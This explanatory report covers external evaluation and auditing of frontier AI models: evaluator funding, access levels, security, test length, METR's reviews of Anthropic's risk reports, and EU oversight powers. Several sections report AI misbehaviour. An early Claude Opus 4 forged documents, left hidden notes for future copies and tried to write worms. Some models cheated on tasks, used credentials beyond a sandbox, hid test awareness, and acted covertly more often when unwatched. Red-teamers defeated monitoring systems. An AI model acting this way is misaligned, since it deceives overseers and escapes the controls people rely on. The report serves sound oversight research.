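METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its supporters include several foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organisation was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

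METR accepts large amounts of free model use that developers would normally charge for. It lists this separately from its funding, but OpenAI counts free or subsidised use as a form of payment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

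Apollo Research asks developers to pay a fair market price for its evaluations. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation. The foundation Open Philanthropy helped fund Apollo's launch. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and setting up a separate team to build safety products (Apollo Research, 2026). If developers buy those products, Apollo will have another reason to stay on good terms with them.

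FAR.AI, a research organisation that also works for developers, charges them market rates where practical but caps their share of its revenue at 10%, according to *We are committed to transparency*.

METR's policy is the best answer to the charge that a developer could buy a favourable result, but METR still needs access to a developer's next model. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor whose fee is guaranteed may still suspect that future work or access depends on pleasing the company. NRC inspectors don't have this worry, because a reactor operator must let them in regardless of what they found last time.

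### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under contract extracts that OpenAI has published, the outputs of unreleased models, the work evaluators produce by using them, and the terms of the contract are all confidential. One extract lets researchers publish noncommercial work without approval if it is based on the publicly available version of the model.

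Under terms like these, an evaluator can repeat a test after launch and publish what it finds, but it needs OpenAI's permission to warn the public before launch. The developer therefore controls the evaluator's main source of influence. OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular, but readers cannot tell what its review removed.

METR's earliest terms were stricter. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found in its 2023 pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which is partly why it asked people, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, not to call those tests audits. By contrast, METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI postponed the general launch of GPT-5.6 that day at the government's request, so outsiders could read METR's findings 13 days before the launch.

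For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence from the companies. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had a say in how that evidence was used, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR therefore saw information about all four competitors that none of them has about the others, but each company kept some control over what the public could learn.

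The evaluators also have their own secrecy rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. Apollo gives every new project its highest level of secrecy and requires a reason to lower it.

### What each level of access reveals

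In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. They treat company documents as a separate kind of access, because a developer can share a great deal about a model without giving access to the model itself. The table shows their scheme, with the main additions to black-box access on separate lines.

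| Access | What the evaluator can do | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product after launch | What can an ordinary user get from the model? |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers | Does the model do something dangerous when asked? |
| Black-box without safeguards | Test a version that does not refuse, with its filters off | What could someone do after getting past the safeguards? |
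| Black-box with visible reasoning | Read the reasoning that the model writes before answering | Did the model fail, refuse or hold back on purpose? |
| Grey-box | See the probabilities of possible outputs, or train the model further on chosen data | How likely is a rare answer, and what could extra training bring out? |
| White-box | Examine and change the model's internal calculations | Does the model recognise something, such as a test, without writing it down? |
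| Company documents | Read about training data, safeguards and internal tests | Does the company's evidence support its conclusion? |

Grey-box access helps most with rare behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. A black-box tester who asks 100 times will probably never see it:

chance of seeing no dangerous answer = 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.90

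A tester who can see the model's output probabilities could read the 1 in 1,000 figure from a single attempt. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous plan in many ways, each with a tiny probability.

Documents help an evaluator check the developer's own tests. At the lowest level of access, the developer only makes statements about those tests. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With full reports and transcripts, METR could have compared the findings itself and checked whether OpenAI had chosen its most favourable runs.

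More of one kind of access does not always make up for too little of another. Charnock and colleagues note that a hidden backdoor is very hard to detect with black-box testing, even for an evaluator with the complete training data. Documents are also of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them.

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed commercial models. They thought developers could clearly provide grey-box access, because it was unlikely to pose significant security risks and they expected existing safeguards to handle any that remained. Companies had already granted parts of this access. OpenAI, for instance, had let some outsiders train models on their own data.

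### Apollo's case for looking inside

In May 2026, Apollo Research argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* that black-box tests were no longer enough to detect deception, because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. The paper was a joint project with AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works.

Its main evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers from Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model while it worked. In the scenarios they used, removing passages about the possibility that it was being tested raised o3's rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

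A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model stated its suspicion. A tester who relied on the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt), its raw reasoning and versions of it with fewer safeguards, and to be able to train it further. If a developer can suppress the internal signals linked to test awareness, Apollo wants to use the same technique to see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. In general, it thinks outside evaluators should get whatever access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators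 do not need it.

The o3 experiment is good evidence that test awareness can distort results, but it does not show that evaluators need access to activations, because it required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning. The Mythos Preview figures support that claim better, though they depend on Anthropic having interpreted the activations correctly. Apollo sells evaluations, so it would gain if more demanding ones became standard. The argument for equal access is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because if a developer concludes from a model's internal activity that the model is safe, an outsider who sees only text cannot check that inference.

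### The security objections

Developers worry that an evaluator could steal a model, leak it or lose control of a password. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes these risks for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank. The project drew on 39 experts and had support from Google.

They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous access overall, since an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Read access to the internals carries a high risk of theft, because someone who copies the weights has the whole model. Black-box access is safer, but it still lets someone collect answers in bulk and train an imitation on them. Grey-box access falls in between. Researchers have shown, for example, that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design.

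The ratings are rough. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that many of their real examples did not involve evaluators. In one case that comes close to involving them, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

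The taskforce proposes that evaluators work in protected computing environments from which they cannot export model weights. Developers would give them only the access a task requires, through accounts that expire automatically. Evaluators would use hardware security keys, and their staff would pass security screening. Contracts would require them to report breaches and destroy data. Developers would be responsible for the technical controls and would share responsibility for most of the other measures with evaluators.

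Technical controls protect some secrets better than others. A developer can prevent an evaluator from copying a huge training dataset by limiting how much data leaves its computers. But Apollo points out that a few sentences can convey a valuable training method, and no technical control can make an evaluator forget it. Developers usually protect such secrets with non-disclosure agreements, which can also keep safety findings from the public.

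The taskforce's proposals also conflict with keeping the developer from observing the tests, which Brundage and colleagues and UK AISI both want. To detect theft, Hurel and colleagues want evaluators' sessions recorded and their queries reviewed. A secure enclave, which hides a computation even from the computer's owner, could help with both problems. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

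### How long the tests last

UK AISI tested the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November 2026. METR spent longer on each of two projects that year, but neither was a test of a new model. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. METR published the results in March. In the other, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. METR published those results in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

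In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

In one to three weeks, an evaluator can run tests it already has and try familiar ways around a model's safeguards. It usually lacks the time to design new tests, build software that helps the model perform at its best, or repeat tests that went wrong. If each round of running a test, studying the results and fixing any faults takes two working days, an evaluator can finish two rounds in a working week and ten in 20 business days. More computers won't help much, because each round depends on what the evaluator learned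 from the last.

Even a short test can show that a model is dangerous, for example if the model writes a working attack on the second day. But if the model fails all week, the evaluator may not have found how to get its best performance.

Longer tests have drawbacks too. They can delay a launch and take up the developer's staff time. The developer may also keep changing the model, so that the version it releases differs from the one the evaluator tested.

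Apollo proposes a "training-run assessment", which would begin before the model is finished. Outsiders would test earlier versions of the model, inspect the material it learned from and review how the developer responded to warning signs. A model might reveal an unwanted goal halfway through training and hide it by the end. The developer might cause this by accident if it trains the model on better-looking reasoning each time it sees something alarming. Because the assessment would run alongside training, Apollo does not expect it to delay releases.

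The proposal would give evaluators more time but make access harder to get, since training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo also says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody yet knows the right way to look for it. It suggests practising on old training runs, whose details are less sensitive. In another post, Apollo argues for evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees, which would make them more like the NRC's resident inspectors.

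### Apollo's advice against an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had given Apollo access to the model, and Apollo tested whether it would scheme when deception helped it reach a goal. In most of the tests, Apollo instructed the model to pursue its goal at any cost.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the early version tried to undermine its developers much more actively than earlier models Apollo had studied, and that it sometimes kept up a deception when questioned. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading worms. These attempts would probably not have worked, but Apollo advised against using that version inside or outside the company.

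Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of the problem to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, which a model receives before a user's first message. It considered the scenarios artificial but took the results seriously. After further training, Anthropic was confident that it had fixed the excessive obedience, and it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It did not ask Apollo to repeat the full set of tests on the final version. The public learned of Apollo's advice from the system card published with the model.

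Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned about, but it already knew of the fault and would probably have corrected it anyway. The case is therefore weak evidence that an outside evaluator can stop a launch. The decision not to repeat the tests is a bigger concern, because Apollo had raised the objection but Anthropic alone decided that it had been resolved. By contrast, when the Davis-Besse reactor was shut in 2002, its operator needed the NRC's approval to restart it.

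Anthropic deserves credit for publishing advice it could have kept private, as the AEC tried to do with its advisers' doubts about Fermi 1.

METR's two 2026 studies of monitoring systems also produced unwelcome findings, but a company can act on findings of this kind without postponing a launch, because it can repair its monitoring while its models remain in use. It would give up more by following advice not to release a model.

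### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels would distinguish an evaluator who found nothing alarming in a week of black-box access from one who found nothing alarming in months inside the company. An audit could reach a high level and still find that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Access | Auditors | What they could still miss |
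|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions, visible reasoning and some company information | One organisation that discloses its conflicts of interest | Deliberate concealment, or practices that differ from the documents |
| 2: moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal documents, samples of records and staff interviews | Accredited auditors with varied income and waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
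| 3: high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Several accredited auditors, none dependent on one client, under an oversight body | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous, with unannounced inspections | All of the above, plus computer hardware and tamper-evident records | Separate teams that the company does not choose, probably with government involvement | Unknown methods of evasion, or hardware compromised before delivery |

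The first level of audit mainly covers one AI system. Higher levels cover more of the company, because thorough testing of a public model reveals little about a more powerful one that staff use internally. Auditors at the first level largely trust what the company tells them, while those at the fourth assume it may be trying to deceive them, as arms control inspectors do.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the third might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

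By this standard, the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took less than a week, were too short even for the first level. METR's Frontier Risk Report had some features of the second level, including the use of internal models and non-public evidence. Cost seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. The $71 million that METR raised in six months would pay for more than 100 first-level audits, but METR cannot use donations to make a developer agree to an audit or delay a launch.

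### Who decides how deep a test goes

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, leaves more to its members' judgment. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes developers engaging outside assessors when, and as deeply as, they think will be most useful, given the model, how people will use it, the assessors' qualifications and the level of risk. Outsiders might only check the company's methods or repeat a few tests if a model is far from a danger threshold, but might also apply their own methods if it is close to one.

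Brundage and colleagues also want deeper audits where the risk is greater. They disagree with the Forum mainly about who should decide how deep an audit goes. They want a minimum level of auditing for every frontier developer, and auditors who can widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. Under the Forum's approach, the developer chooses the assessor and judges how much checking the model needs.

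The Forum's approach is practical because few organisations can do this work well, and having them spend weeks examining every minor update would waste their time. They also have no agreed technical standards to apply. But a developer's estimate of the risk is one of the things an outsider is supposed to check. If the developer wrongly rates a model as low-risk, it will also have a reason to order a light review, which is less likely to expose the mistake.

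## Outside review of developers' own risk reports

A reviewer of a risk report judges whether the developer's evidence, most of which the reviewer did not collect, supports the developer's conclusion. Such a review differs from a private evaluator's tests of what a model does, and it is the closest AI practice to an ACRS letter. But the NRC must wait for the ACRS letter before it licenses a new power reactor, whereas METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports all concerned models that were already public.

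### The argument in the 2025 pilot report

Anthropic published its first such report in October 2025. It covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) said that its safety policy did not depend on the report, because Opus 4 had not reached the relevant threshold. Bowman and colleagues wrote the report as practice for obligations the company might take on later, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

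The report examined nine ways in which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or distorting decisions inside a government. Three general claims counted against all nine:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
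3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

These claims describe three layers of protection, but the layers are not independent. A model without dangerous goals would not attempt sabotage, a model with such goals would probably fail, and Anthropic would probably notice the attempt. Much of the evidence for the third claim came from tests of the model's behaviour, which show little if the model is capable enough to hide what it is doing. A mistake about the second claim would therefore also weaken the third.

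### What METR saw

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, about three months after the release of Opus 4, and published it on 28 October. This took about ten weeks, whereas outside testers usually had about a week with a new model.

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, a review by its internal critics, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed its threshold for autonomy. It also let METR ask Apollo Research about testing an early version of the model.

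METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason for the model's written reasoning to look misleadingly innocent. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The review therefore relied on Anthropic's honesty at several points.

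METR's follow-up questions did uncover a mistake. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them without giving them up. Anthropic first told METR that it had put only a negligible amount of this pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Tests of the finished model might never have revealed the mistake.

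METR also checked what Anthropic had removed from the public version, mainly technical details of how it trains models and how its models differ, and considered the cuts reasonable. It asked Anthropic to summarise two removed passages that mattered to METR's conclusions, and the final report included some of that information. Readers could not see the rest, but METR stated that nothing else Anthropic had cut was material to its assessment.

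### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR agreed that the risk was low, both overall and for each of the nine routes to catastrophe. It accepted the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two, but the final review listed three significant issues.

METR's first objection was to Anthropic's argument that a deceptive model would have to work out its deception in writing, where monitors could see it. METR replied that a model might learn in training to stay silent about a bad goal as a habit, without needing a written plan. The second objection was that Opus 4 might recognise a test without writing this down, so Anthropic had overstated how reliable its behavioural tests were. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, particularly poisoning training data and undermining safety research, which might be fairly easy if the company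 took few precautions.

METR still considered serious hidden misbehaviour unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models offered some reassurance. This is a reasonable basis for judging Opus 4, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had revised its report to address many of METR's criticisms. It also checked the review before publication under a confidentiality agreement, but made no changes to it.

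### Two reviews in 2026

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, covering Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026, and METR officially began its review the next day. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it raised two main objections.

One concern was that Anthropic's behavioural tests might miss some misbehaviour. METR knew of several minor kinds that the tests had not caught. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in identical ways. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. This made METR less worried about that result but more inclined to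 suspect undetected problems in the other experiments.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR examined that survey more closely in its next review, which covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about AI automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

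Five of the 16 had at first given higher answers. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five but not with the other eleven, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR had accepted that all five changed their minds, but it learned in its second review that one had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

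The miscount was small, but METR said that with only the report to go on, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months with no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. In March, METR (2026) had similarly said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use.

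Evidence from a model's public use is available to a reviewer only after launch. METR found a gap in Anthropic's evidence much like the one the ACRS had found at Fermi 1, but by then months of public use had supplied some of the missing evidence. If METR had reviewed the model before launch, it might have had to say that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low.

| Review | Dates | METR's view of the conclusion | What Anthropic changed |
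|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Agreed | Revised its account of training pressure and answered many other criticisms |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | Agreed, with two main objections | Revised the text, which removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 and less capable models | 6 March to 8 May 2026 | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | Was expected to correct the survey result |

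Anthropic kept its conclusion in all three cases, and the reviews came too late to affect a release date. But the reviews improved Anthropic's arguments, and METR sometimes raised its ratings as a result. For example, METR at first only mostly agreed that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, because Anthropic had considered just one stage of training. METR fully agreed after Anthropic revised that part.

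There is less evidence that the reviews changed a safeguard. In March METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its use of the programming tool Claude Code, instead of 10%, but the review does not record a response. The clearest change in practice came from the pilot, after which Anthropic suggested ways to put less training pressure on the reasoning of future models.

In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. This could bias the public record, since a company might allow only favourable reviews to appear. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so that people would notice if none appeared. It also let METR publish the severe May verdict without redactions. METR wants future pre-publication checks to cover only confidential details. METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report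 (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed four developers and did not need their approval to be published.

### OpenAI's worst-case method

In 2025 OpenAI asked outsiders to review a method for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, before it released them. Anyone can download, run and further train open-weight models. A developer cannot withdraw such a model once people have copies, or rely on its safeguards, since users may remove them.

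OpenAI therefore tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, then compared them with other models. OpenAI reasoned that if its own experts could not make the model dangerous enough to reach the company's "High" threshold, an attacker with fewer resources probably couldn't either. OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model stayed below the threshold in both areas.

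This argument depends on how hard OpenAI tried and how good its methods were, and the outside reviewers examined both. According to METR (2025), OpenAI gave METR and the other reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and records of tests on o4-mini, an existing model on which OpenAI had tried the method. The reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

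METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported receiving 22 from all the reviewers and acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as most urgent. It added training data, replaced an outdated biology test, introduced a new one, and clarified its assumptions about attackers.

The gpt-oss reviewers had less to examine than METR had in its reviews of Anthropic, but they saw it early enough for OpenAI to change its experiments. Even a perfect review of the method would have left it uncertain what the models could later be trained to do, because people can keep the weights for years and may find better ways to train them.

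### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. It must also explain the company's evidence, its safeguards and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

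Outside review is compulsory only if a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, which the February version defined as one able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic must also have removed so much from the public version that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusion. The company's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether a report meets the second condition. As late as September, Anthropic reported that AI had not doubled the pace of its development, so the requirement seems not to have applied to the reports METR examined.

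Anthropic selects the reviewers. They must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and the individuals involved must have no close personal relationships with its staff. Under the February version, the company only had to consult its board and the Trust about its choice. In April, the Trust gained the power to approve reviewers and request reviews.

Anthropic may redact the public report for reasons including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and they comment on whether the public redactions are fair. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic. METR's May review began after these terms took effect but was still subject to a veto, perhaps because it was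 a pilot. A July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to disclose the existence of each redaction.

Anthropic can release a model before outside reviewers finish. It sends them a risk report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Meanwhile, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve the report and any launch plans, using whatever outside feedback they have. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees a report, and may require this later. But risk reports are scheduled separately from model releases, so a new model can launch between reports with only the company's analysis. METR's reviews took about four, nine and ten weeks, so 30 days may be too short for a thorough review.

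### The commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter policy, which committed it to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

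Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition applies. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks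 that is appropriate.

The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Those promises had given the policy some of its value, because an employee or official could expect Anthropic to stop in certain circumstances even if stopping became expensive. Saying that Anthropic may pause gives them no such assurance, since any company is free to pause.

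Anthropic's argument is much stronger against a long pause by one company than against a short delay. If Anthropic waited 30 days for a reviewer's comments, it would lose some sales and perhaps some of its lead, but the wait would be very unlikely to end its safety research. The company could have dropped the promise of an open-ended pause and still promised to wait for a review.

### The "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

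Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of dangerous behaviour by its models during 2026. Anthropic (2026) first described this risk as "low" in the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5, then corrected the word to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the document. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised the rating to "low" in a risk report on 14 August.

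Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. METR had warned in both sabotage reviews that Anthropic's behavioural tests might miss problems, but the company kept its "very low" rating until real incidents prompted a change.

The rating for Mythos 5.2 in November was again "low". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and recorded how often it used passwords or files from outside. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which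 Anthropic said made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Better recognition of tests could explain part of the fall from 39% to 3.1%, so Anthropic had to judge how much to trust it.

UK AISI found that a pre-release version usually considered whether it was being tested, which supports Anthropic's warning. But the institute did not assess Anthropic's reasoning for the rating, and no outsider has published a review of that reasoning comparable to METR's work on Opus 4.6.

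The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, in which Anthropic first raised the rating, but had not done so when the report appeared. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) thought the Trust should at least request one next time. A review would have been particularly useful in August, because Anthropic had just become less confident in its own assessment.

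## Who can lawfully delay an AI model

Anthropic can launch a model before its outside reviewers finish because no law requires it to wait. An American reactor may not run without a licence, and the applicant must show that the plant is safe. Developers may release most AI models unless someone with legal authority shows cause to stop them.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that after every available test, an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The official will refuse permission if the developer must show that the model is safe, but cannot stop the launch if the official must show that it is probably dangerous.

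The burden of proof also affects how much evidence companies produce. A company waiting for a reactor licence has a reason to produce evidence because it loses money until it answers the regulator's questions, while an AI developer that may launch without approval gains little from running a test that could go badly.

Once a reactor has its licence, the NRC needs grounds to stop it, and at Davis-Besse many of the agency's staff thought they needed absolute proof. An AI model needs no such licence, so from the start a government needs grounds to stop it.

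UK AISI declined to certify models in 2024 because it thought the science was too immature. An agency that licensed AI models would face the same difficulty, and might delay harmless models for months or approve dangerous ones based on weak tests.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives an outside body more legal power over AI models than any AI-specific American law does, but developers do not need the European Commission's approval to launch a model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks.

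Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It has four main powers, which it would normally use in this order:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. It can evaluate the model, after consulting a board of national representatives, if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this with a formal alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work and may demand access to the model, including its source code.
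3. It can tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it demands measures to reduce a risk, its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a demand. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office may hold talks with the developer before it evaluates a model or demands changes. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

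These steps protect developers from hasty decisions, but they suit a model already on sale better than one due for release next week. The Commission's power is also limited to the EU, so a developer could withhold a disputed model there and sell it elsewhere, although few would want to give up so large a market for long.

### What the Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

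Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own testing. Evaluators must know the relevant risk well, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and computing power. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without their permission. UK AISI also seeks this protection.

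Access can include the model's internal activations, its raw reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". The developer first decides what is appropriate, and the AI Office can dispute that decision later. The fixed assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would leave less to dispute.

The Code has two exceptions. One lets a developer skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe on that risk as a model that has been through the full process. This saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates, but it relies on the developer's own comparison of the two models. If the newer model is better at recognising when it is being tested, it may look safer than it is.

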